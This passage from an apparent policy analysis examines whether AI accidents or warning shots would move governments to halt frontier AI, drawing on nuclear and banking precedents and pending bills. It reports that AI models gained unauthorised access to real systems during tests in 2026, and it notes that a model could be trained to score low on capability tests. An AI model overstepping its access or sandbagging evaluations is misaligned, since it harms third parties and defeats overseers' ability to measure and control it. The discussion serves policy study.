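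The end dates are not equivalent either. Wirecard collapsed when its auditor could not find the money, and no regulator had stopped it. The order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days.

Four such cases cannot establish how often governments act quickly. One of the four governments acted within two weeks on the first set of dates, and three did on the second. Even if the starting dates were undisputed and the cases were a random sample, one in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%, at 95% confidence. The cases are not a random sample, because all four became famous. They omit warnings that proved false. They also omit companies that a government should have stopped but never did, because a delay that has not ended has no length to record. Each case also concerns a single company, and no government has yet halted a country's whole frontier AI industry, so the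 delay in doing that cannot be measured.

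## Accidents and warning shots as triggers for action

When governments finally acted, they usually did so just after a specific event, such as the second 737 MAX crash, Jack Ma's insult to regulators, or a conversation between Amazon's chief executive and the Treasury secretary. Many people who want governments to restrain AI developers therefore expect an accident to prompt them to act. Past accidents suggest that the response depends at least as much on the politics beforehand as on the accident itself.

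### Problems, policies and politics

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy to learn why the government took up some subjects and ignored others that seemed just as pressing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent processes. People come to see some condition as a problem that the government should solve. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. Elections, the public mood and organised groups change what politicians are willing to do. Major change becomes likely only when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window.

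An accident mainly affects how people see the problem. If nobody has a workable proposal, officials tend to adopt whatever is available. In Kingdon's account, policy windows also close quickly because the event drops out of the news, key people change jobs, or officials take some modest step and feel they have dealt with the matter.

Thomas Birkland, who studied accidents, defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The timing matters because a company that learns of an accident months before the government and the public can prepare its own account of what happened.

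In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events had more effect on policy when an organised group was ready to use them. Seismologists and engineers pressed for safer buildings after earthquakes. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

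Nobody knows how often attention fades without any change in policy, because nobody has a full list of the events that might have led to one. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public typically discovers a problem with alarm, learns what solving it would require, and gradually loses interest.

Some of the best measurements concern mass shootings in the United States. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found in 2020 that state legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting. They found no clear effect on the laws passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures, while Republican-controlled legislatures passed more laws that loosened gun restrictions. Shootings thus led to proposals fairly reliably, but the party in power determined whether they became law and in which direction the law moved.

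### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody, but about 140,000 people left the area. A commission appointed by President Carter criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the operators' training and the design of the control room. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans. Power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The United States kept its roughly 70 reactors and finished dozens more.

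On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within four days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors to close for three months, and they never reopened. On 30 June the German parliament voted by a large majority to close all the others in stages by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, slightly late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

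| | United States, 1979 | Germany, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the accident | At home | About 9,000 km |
| Opposition beforehand | A growing movement without a party of its own | A mass movement since the 1970s and a Green party in parliament |
| Plan for closing reactors | None that the government had adopted | A phase-out law from 2002 |
| Next important election | 19 months later | 16 days later |
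| Reactors' share of electricity | About 11% | About 22% |
| Substitutes | Coal and oil, during an oil crisis | Coal, gas, imports and growing renewable power |

Japan, where the accident happened, did less than Germany. Germany does not have tsunamis like Japan's, and an official review that spring found German plants better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. Merkel said the accident had changed her view of the risk because even a technically advanced country had failed to prevent it. In the decision rule's terms, she had raised her estimate of p, the probability that the danger was real.

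P, the political cost of acting, had changed more visibly. On 27 March, Merkel's party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. Keeping the reactors open had become politically riskier for German politicians than closing them.

Closing the reactors was also a familiar policy. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had legislated for a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' working lives only in autumn 2010. After Fukushima, parliament could return to something like the earlier plan, so officials did not have to invent one during a crisis.

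After revolution in Iran disrupted oil supplies, Carter said in December 1979 that the United States did not have the luxury of abandoning nuclear power. American officials now make a similar argument about AI and China. Like Carter, they present a dangerous technology as protection against foreign powers.

Comparing two countries that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference mattered most, but other countries' responses to the same accidents help. France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, kept them after Fukushima. Sweden held a referendum a year after Three Mile Island and resolved to close all its reactors by 2010, yet six were still running in 2024. This suggests that the cost of substitutes matters, and that governments find it much easier to promise action decades ahead than to carry it out.

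Tighter rules can also slow an industry that a government has decided not to stop. American power companies had nearly given up ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, because demand was weak and construction was expensive. Stricter rules after the accident added to the cost. Companies cancelled many planned reactors in the early 1980s, and regulators approved no new ones until 2012. Safety rules for AI might have less effect, because developers expect demand to keep growing.

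The German decision may have been a mistake. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that power companies had replaced the lost nuclear output mainly with coal and imports, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An accident can therefore push a reluctant government to act without leading it to a better decision.

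Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident is encouraging evidence that a government will sometimes close a whole industry. But the closure gave no rival state a military advantage, and the companies had more than a decade to prepare. Halting frontier AI could give a rival such an advantage, and companies would have less time to prepare.

### Why an AI accident might change minds

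A warning shot is an AI incident that reveals a serious danger without causing irreversible catastrophe. The argument that one would prompt government action is that most legislators have never seen an AI system escape human control, so warnings about it sound like fiction. An incident would give them something concrete to respond to, and everyone would know that everyone else had seen it too.

ChatGPT gives some support to the argument that warning shots prompt governments to act. Its release in late 2022 hurt nobody, but it surprised people who had thought computers could not converse. Within about a year, several governments had held a summit on AI safety, Britain and the United States had announced institutes to test models, and European legislators had added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. The governments did not agree on any binding international limits.

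The decision rule gives a rough idea of how informative an incident would have to be. In the earlier example, halting frontier development became worthwhile once officials put the danger at about 5.4%. An official who starts at 2% would pass that point after an incident about 2.8 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. For an official who starts at 0.5%, that ratio would have to be about 11, so the same incident can convince one honest official but not another.

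Concern also does not guarantee action. Guest's *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* describes a point after which extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". Officials who fully understood the danger might still have too little time to act, or might think the benefits of advanced AI were worth the risk. They might also fail to reach an agreement with a rival state that each side trusted the other to keep.

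An August 2026 essay called *Warning shots* argues that governments don't need a disaster to act on AI. In the past, politicians could often wait for one before acting because it threatened other people, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Once they understood this, they would treat AI like a possible war. The essay cites nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one.

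The nuclear example is less reassuring than the essay suggests, because leaders can take the danger of a weapon extremely seriously and respond by building it. The American government understood the danger of an atomic bomb and built one, partly because it feared that Germany would do so first. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet programme. Both countries later said they wanted disarmament, but they could not agree on terms.

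### How a warning shot could fail

People may not know that AI caused the harm. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore, the founder of a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment causing thousands of deaths. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that people who no longer share trusted sources of information can easily reinterpret or dismiss a warning.

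A longer analysis, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, sets out eight conditions for a warning shot to succeed. The event must be likely and come early enough for a response. It should be sudden, shocking and unexpected. The public must connect it with AI and become hostile to further development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready. The analysis applies most of these conditions to several possible disasters and finds weaknesses in each as a warning shot. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, for example, investigators might never establish its role, just as they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Governments would also want AI to help develop treatments.

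Even if everyone agreed that AI was involved, officials could blame the person who misused it. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting frontier development, imagines how developers would respond to a terrorist attack carried out with AI. They might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must quickly build a better system for defence. Blaming misuse could be partly correct. If misuse caused the attack, restricting access would be sensible, but it would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

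People may also come to see incidents as normal if each is only slightly worse than the one a few months before, so that no single incident seems to call for a decision. A 2025 experiment on climate change by Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues offers a parallel. Participants thought warming had a greater impact when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a graph of gradually rising temperatures.

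A careful official should sometimes become more worried as incidents accumulate, though. Suppose that each of two incidents is twice as likely to occur if the danger is real. If the incidents are independent, together they raise the estimated probability of danger from 2% to about 7.5%, which is enough to justify action in the earlier example. If both have the same cause, such as one badly configured test, the second adds almost nothing, and the estimate stays near the 3.9% it reached after the first. Whether officials who stay calm after a series of incidents are being complacent therefore depends largely on whether the incidents share a cause.

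For people who want restraint, the least helpful response to a warning shot would be a race to acquire the capability that caused the alarm. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes software that lets one military drone defeat ten others. Generals who saw this would probably ask for the software. According to the paper, any hostility to AI would likely come mainly from governments that were far behind. In the decision rule, such an event raises R, the harm to a state's position against its rivals, as well as p.

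COVID-19 is the precedent sceptics cite most often. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, points out that even after the pandemic had killed millions of people, governments did not impose a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although few scientists did this work and no large industry depended on it. Soares concludes that governments are unlikely to manage the harder task of restraining AI.

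People replying to Soares object that COVID-19 is only one example, and that governments that fail badly at one task can be competent at another. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, even though many states wanted them. One person cites a conclusion they attribute to the researcher Anders Sandberg, that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. This supports Soares, because governments want advanced AI very much. Another says a warning shot might persuade developers to do more safety work even if it did not move governments to act.

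The record on virus research has also improved slightly. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that by 2025, five years after the pandemic began, the American government seemed inclined to stop funding the riskiest experiments. There was still little international coordination.

A determined group can act much faster, though not always against the right target. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to win support for an invasion, although Iraq had not carried them out. The same website suggests that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban far more dangerous systems, which would require people in government who already wanted such a ban.

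### The break-ins of summer 2026

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). In August, Meta became the third large developer to report such an incident. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models against real people and organisations during its own tests. By 10 September, CBS News was covering a fourth disclosure by Anthropic.

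These events met some of Birkland's conditions. They were new, did real harm, and suggested that worse harm was possible. But the public learned of them late. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests, and the behaviour that led to the intrusion had begun in May.

Few governments have rules that would reveal such events sooner. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the twenty legally requires near misses to be reported. Many places rely on older reporting rules, such as those for personal data leaks or service interruptions, and a serious AI incident might involve neither. California's SB 53 does require large developers to report loss-of-control incidents, but early warning shots may be hard to identify, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

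The causes were also open to dispute. The company that ran Meta's test said a configuration error had given the model internet access, as in Anthropic's case, and stressed that the model had not escaped. The British institute had deliberately connected its models to the internet and switched off some safeguards, although its researchers could not fully explain why the models turned to real targets. One official could reasonably blame careless testing, while another could reply that a model that attacks strangers whenever people fail to prevent it is dangerous in itself. Because the Anthropic and Meta incidents partly shared a cause, they are weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be.

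Three months after the Hugging Face break-in, experts still disagreed about the danger of losing control of AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, judged most components of a loss-of-control scenario only weakly plausible, but argued that the remaining uncertainty was large enough to deserve sustained attention. A government could cite the review to justify either waiting or acting.

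The companies' practices changed more than the law did. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests while they added monitoring. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. The British institute began building tighter network controls. The American government finished its voluntary review framework in August, but President Trump had ordered it in June, before the break-ins became public.

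No American law or binding rule followed that summer. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether the episode had reached that level. Even a trigger that a company sets in advance is of limited use to a government if only the company can decide whether an event has set it off.

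In June, a jailbreak that had harmed nobody led the government to restrict two Anthropic models within about a day. It issued no comparable order against OpenAI after a real company had suffered a break-in. Anthropic's poor relations with the White House may have contributed to the difference. But Fable 5 was on public sale, whereas OpenAI had already locked away its prototype, so an order would have had less to stop. A more serious event does not necessarily bring a stronger response. Officials in June had a specific product to restrict, a way to restrict it by letter, and a danger that fitted their existing worries about foreign hackers.

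Ordinary people had also barely felt the break-ins. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* contrasts the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, with earlier attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. The pipeline attackers never touched its control systems, but Americans remember queuing for petrol. The attacks in Ukraine were technically more impressive, but are little remembered outside the security profession. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that most voters had never heard of, was more like the Ukrainian attacks.

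### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned. Coxon wrote that the two companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems. Coxon did not call their safety work fake, but said it could not withstand the pressure of competition. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

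This was testimony about a danger, and no new accident had occurred. Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate that nobody could check against physical evidence, as investigators can after an aircraft crash. But it came from a senior employee with a commercial reason to keep quiet, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Sceptics have long suspected that developers exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. Coxon anticipated this charge and denied it.

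Members of Congress reacted at once. One House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026) reports alarm in both parties. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, urged Washington to wake up. Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz talked about legislation on catastrophic risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. That week, OpenAI said it would support mandatory national safety requirements.

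Within days Amodei had called for a slowdown and Trump had refused. Less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, Garekar found that congressional leaders thought something should be done but had no firm plans. Luna's proposal, Cruz's legislation and Sanders's ban also differed widely, so the alarmed legislators had not yet agreed on a policy. By early December Congress had passed none of them.

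The clearest policy change was the voluntary White House Accord, which came three weeks after Coxon resigned. The warnings probably hastened it, though the approaching election also gave Trump a reason to want it. Kingdon described how a modest step like this can close a policy window.

### The November report

On 24 November the news site Axios published an account based on more than two dozen sources. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

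The sources were anonymous, and the companies did not publish the tests, so outsiders could not judge how serious the failures were. But the companies did not dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

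Anthropic's point also applies to the government's June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly limited outside access to their models. Such restrictions would have little effect on a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that leading Democrats called for new restrictions the next day. The White House announced its deadlines under the Accord nine days after the account appeared, but officials did not present them as a response to the employees' fears. No government ordered either company to stop training or to show its unreleased models to inspectors.

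By then Kingdon's requirement of a recognised problem was largely met, and legislators had several bills to choose from. There was still no political opening in the White House, although Democrats had swept the midterm elections three weeks before the account appeared. A new Congress would meet in January, but any bill it passed would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to become law.

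## Arrangements that make action easier

Kingdon's policy windows can close within weeks, so a government that waits for an accident before designing a response may still be arguing about it when the public loses interest. A government can prepare by setting rules in advance, choosing measures it can undo, giving the decision to people with less to lose, or getting a rival to promise restraint. These arrangements lower E, P or R, the economic, political and rivalry losses in the decision rule.

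### Rules for closing a bank

Congress passed a law in 1991 that gave American regulators less freedom to wait, because they had delayed acting against insolvent savings and loan associations. The law introduced prompt corrective action, which ties the regulator's response to a bank's capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first.

| Category | Capital | What has to happen |
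|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 6% to 8% | The bank limits its growth, stops paying dividends and submits a plan to raise capital, usually within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The regulator also takes at least one stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
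| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator appoints a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

The table simplifies the rule. A bank has to meet several ratios, and missing any one can move it down a category. An undercapitalised bank that does not produce an acceptable plan also moves down. The regulator can postpone closure if the FDIC agrees. After about nine months, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank still has positive net worth and officials certify that it is viable.

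The rule lowers P because a regulator can tell the bank's owners, and any legislators who side with them, that the law requires closure. It also lowers E because, if the regulator closes a bank that still has capital equal to 2% of its assets, depositors lose nothing unless the assets are worth over 2% less than the bank recorded.

### What the bank rules achieved

Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital ratios after the rule took effect, without making riskier loans to compensate. But the 1990s were mostly good years for banks, and the rule did much less in the crisis that began in 2008. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that had failed after going through prompt corrective action for low capital had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, the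 losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through it.

One reason is that banks are slow to record losses on bad loans, so their reported capital falls late. In 2017, Rebel Cole and Lawrence White used a measure that counted those loans sooner and estimated that regulators could have closed the typical failed bank more than a year earlier, which would have saved about 37% of the insurer's costs.

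Regulators could also avoid the rule by measuring generously. In May 2008 IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, received $18 million from its parent company. Its regulator let it record the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top category on paper, but it failed in July.

Silicon Valley Bank was also in the top category when it failed in March 2023. Its long-term bonds had lost about $15 billion in market value, nearly as much as its capital, but accounting rules let it ignore the loss as long as it intended to keep the bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Officials then guaranteed every deposit, as they had at Continental Illinois.

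A 2010 law requires the largest American banks to write living wills, plans for going through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. Regulators can reject a plan, restrict the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight most important banks, and that December they barred Wells Fargo from some kinds of expansion until it corrected its plan. Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu estimated from the price of bank debt that investors thought a government rescue was much less likely after 2008 than before. Living wills may have contributed, but so did other new rules, including one that made banks issue debt that absorbs losses.

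The Swiss authorities had a similar plan for Credit Suisse when it neared collapse in March 2023, but they arranged for UBS to buy the bank, with state guarantees, instead of using the plan. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that following the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. The plan gave the government a way to act but did not lower E enough for it to do so.

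### Looking for a trigger for AI

AI regulators have no agreed equivalent of a capital ratio. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, examines two November 2026 proposals for shutdown powers. California's governor recommended that the state be able to order a shutdown in an emergency, and a bill outlined in Congress would allow one in cases of "serious and immediate danger". With either power, officials would have to decide under pressure what evidence was enough to justify a shutdown.

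Putting numbers in the law does not necessarily make action easier. The July text of another bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), defines a catastrophic risk partly by the same casualty and dollar-damage figures as Anthropic's leaked draft. Those figures describe harm that a model might do in the future, which somebody still has to forecast, whereas a capital ratio, despite its faults, describes a bank's present condition.

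| Possible trigger | Advantage | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Officials can know it before training starts | Better methods produce the same abilities with less computing |
| Score on a test of a dangerous ability | Closely related to possible harm | A developer could train a model to score low, and nobody tests for unknown dangers |
| A loss-of-control incident | Concrete and easy to explain | It may come too late, or the developer may not report it |
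| Share of AI research done by AI | Rises before abilities do | Nobody has an agreed way to measure it |
| A missed deadline for an audit or for access | Anyone can check it | It reveals little about how dangerous the model is |

Congress may improve measurement of AI's role in research. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, to track how much AI systems develop later models on their own.

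The right response to a trigger depends on how often the trigger is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, it would flag 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so only about 30% of flagged models would be dangerous. A law that closed a company after one bad result would usually close a company whose model was safe, and officials would look for ways around it. If the law also required a bad result from a second, independent and equally accurate test, about 77% of the models that failed both would be dangerous, but the law would miss nearly two of the five dangerous models.

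The bank rule avoids some of this difficulty because it begins with mild measures. An AI law could similarly require a pause and closer inspection after a first bad result, and a long halt only after a second. It could also automatically restrict a developer that refused to admit evaluators by a set date, just as the bank rule penalizes banks that submit no acceptable plan. This restriction would not require anyone to measure danger, and a developer could not gain time by withholding information.

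### Measures a government can undo

If a government closes a company by mistake, it may be unable to reverse the damage. Arthur Andersen's successful appeal did not bring back its staff or clients. An AI developer's researchers would also leave, perhaps for a competitor, and somebody would have to take charge of its models.

A government can fairly easily reverse an order that withdraws a model from sale, because the developer keeps the model and can put it back online. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can also resume a paused training run from the latest copy. A cap on computing power is also reversible. While it is in force, some of the idle chips could serve customers, though suppliers would still expect payment.

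A temporary pause can be worthwhile even when a full halt is not. In the earlier example, a halt would cost 65 and avert 60% of a harm of 2,000. If officials put the danger at 4%, the expected benefit is 48, so they should not order a halt. But suppose they could pause development for a month, at a cost of 3, while they run the test described above. The test has a 12.8% chance of flagging the model, and a flag would raise their estimate of the danger to 25%, easily enough to justify a halt. Together, the pause and the test are worth about 27 after costs.

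Most of that value comes from the test. If officials ran it while development continued, the share of harm they could avert would fall by a tenth during the month, but the test would still be worth about 26, so the pause itself adds less than 1. A pause with no plan to learn anything would lose more value than it gained, unless the danger was likely to arrive during that month.

Reversible measures are also easy for the government to abandon. The Commerce Department, for example, lifted its June order after 18 days. A law can require evidence before the government lifts an order, but companies will then resist the order harder at the start. No government can reverse the spread of a model that somebody copied before the order took effect.

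### Keeping customers running

A government will find it easier to withdraw a model if hospitals, banks and its own agencies can manage without it. Bureau of AI advises companies to record, for every important AI system, who can disable it, how long that takes and what else would stop working. It also advises them to then rehearse a shutdown on paper and, where feasible, in practice. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. An agency that had rehearsed switching to a second supplier could presumably set a shorter deadline.

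A second supplier helps only if the government doesn't act against it too. If officials withdrew every developer's newest models, customers would need older models kept ready for use, or staff who remembered how to do the work. Customers have little reason to pay for these preparations, since most of the benefit goes to a government that wants to be free to act. Regulators could require such preparations in critical industries, much as they require banks to write living wills.

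A halt to training needs much less of this preparation because existing models stay available. Developers, chipmakers and investors would bear the losses, and no continuity plan would compensate them.

### Three bills and a proposed agency

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest.

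| Bill | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which outside evaluators can prompt | Evaluators report within 72 hours; a provisional order can follow and lasts up to 45 days |
| MONITOR Act | The government, through a licence | Assessments by independent organisations | The developer waits for approval before release |
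| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Tests by government staff inside the companies, against federal standards | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) details the FRONTIER Act's July procedure. The secretary could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination, and the developer would normally have a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. That is about 8% of what Anthropic earned daily in the first nine months of 2026,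 but wilful disobedience would also be a crime.

Trahan has since revised the bill, which in its July version overrode some state safety laws. The revised bill, like the other two, leaves stronger state laws in place. According to Hashim and colleagues, it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

The July version also told evaluators to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model that promised great economic or military advantages could then pass with a higher risk than a less useful one, so the safety assessment itself would include E and R. The standard for using the emergency power was different and did not mention benefits.

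The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act a model goes ahead unless the secretary stops it, so a reluctant secretary can just wait. The MONITOR Act bars a model from sale until officials approve it, so the developer bears any delay. But a release licence would not by itself stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. The SAFE AI Act comes closest of the three to allowing action across the whole frontier, because it would require tests before internal use too. It would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated research.

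The 18-month wait weakens those provisions. At the rate of decline in the earlier example, the share of harm that a halt would avert would fall from 60% to about 9% over that time. Officials would then need to estimate the danger at 36%, rather than 5.4%, to justify a halt. In the meantime, they could use the emergency power only for a danger they considered immediate.

Legislators take little political risk by supporting a power to shut down models. The Office of Rep. Lieu cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed ability to shut models down. Using the power would be riskier, because voters might blame officials for the consequences.

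Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an AI security review agency with its own statute. It would have a standard process for evaluating models, emergency powers written for the purpose, adequate funding, and safeguards against capture. Allied countries could eventually recognise one another's reviews. Rasser objects that during the June shutdown nobody had a trusted way to check Amazon's claim or, even if the claim was correct, to choose a proportionate remedy.

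### Capture, political misuse and lost speed

One objection to such an agency is that the industry would capture it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire private evaluators licensed by the government. Rasser replies that the existing arrangement is a kind of capture, because private companies' unchecked claims determine what the government does. This is a good argument against improvised decisions, but an agency could still come to depend on developers for information, as the FAA did on Boeing.

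In September 2026, a coalition of critics of industry influence, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and for compulsory, independent audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the coalition's letter (ARI, 2026). But NetChoice, an industry trade group, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft law could expose trade secrets.

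A government could also use an agency as a weapon, as the Pentagon used security powers in its dispute with Anthropic. All three bills would give power to a department whose head the president can dismiss. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and court review would offer some protection. The July version would also have made the Act the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would discourage arbitrary orders, but it might also prevent officials from using a faster power in a real emergency. Hashim made a similar complaint about Anthropic's leaked bill, which would arguably have made it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

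Congress could give the agency's head a fixed term, as it has for many regulators, to reduce the influence of a president who wanted to spare or punish a developer. A fixed term might not be enough, since in May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep dismissed members of two independent boards out of office while they challenged their removal. Giving the official a narrow task may matter as much as job security, as it did for William Baxter in the AT&T case.

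A formal process may also be slower than an informal one. In June 2026, officials issued an order about a day after Amazon's warning, whereas an evaluator under the FRONTIER Act could take 72 hours just to refer a danger to the secretary. A new agency would also need staff before it could act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release is effective only if CAISI can keep up with every release. It suggests that with about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

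### A rival's promise

None of these domestic arrangements lowers R much. A rival can lower it by promising to stop too, if the promise can be verified. The state then risks less by stopping, because its rival will not overtake it. Stopping also does more good, because the rival's project no longer threatens a disaster.

In the base case used earlier, a state did best by copying its rival when its own project's risk of disaster was between about 4.5% and 15.9%. Within that range, the state's choice depends on how much it trusts the promise.

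| Risk of disaster if the state continues | Confidence needed that the rival has stopped |
|---|---|
| 6% | 87% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 14% | 16% |

At a 10% risk, for example, the state gains 60 by halting if its rival has stopped and loses 63 if the rival has not, so it needs to be slightly more than half sure that the rival has stopped. Inspections could therefore be useful without being perfect. Leaders who think the danger is small would need the most reliable inspections but have the least reason to pay for them.

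Arms control provides examples of promises made with and without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors visited the other's sites. AI falls between the two cases, since inspectors could check large data centres but might miss small ones.

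A rival's promise matters much less when a government acts against a single company, and it doesn't reduce E or P. A president with a verified Chinese commitment would still face investors, suppliers and voters who might lose money.

### When leaders feel threatened themselves

Some people expect leaders to act once AI threatens their own power, even if they care little about other dangers. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that autocrats are especially vulnerable because an AI system could gain control of an autocracy by manipulating one person. In the decision rule, P becomes negative when AI threatens the leader's position, because inaction is then the politically dangerous choice.

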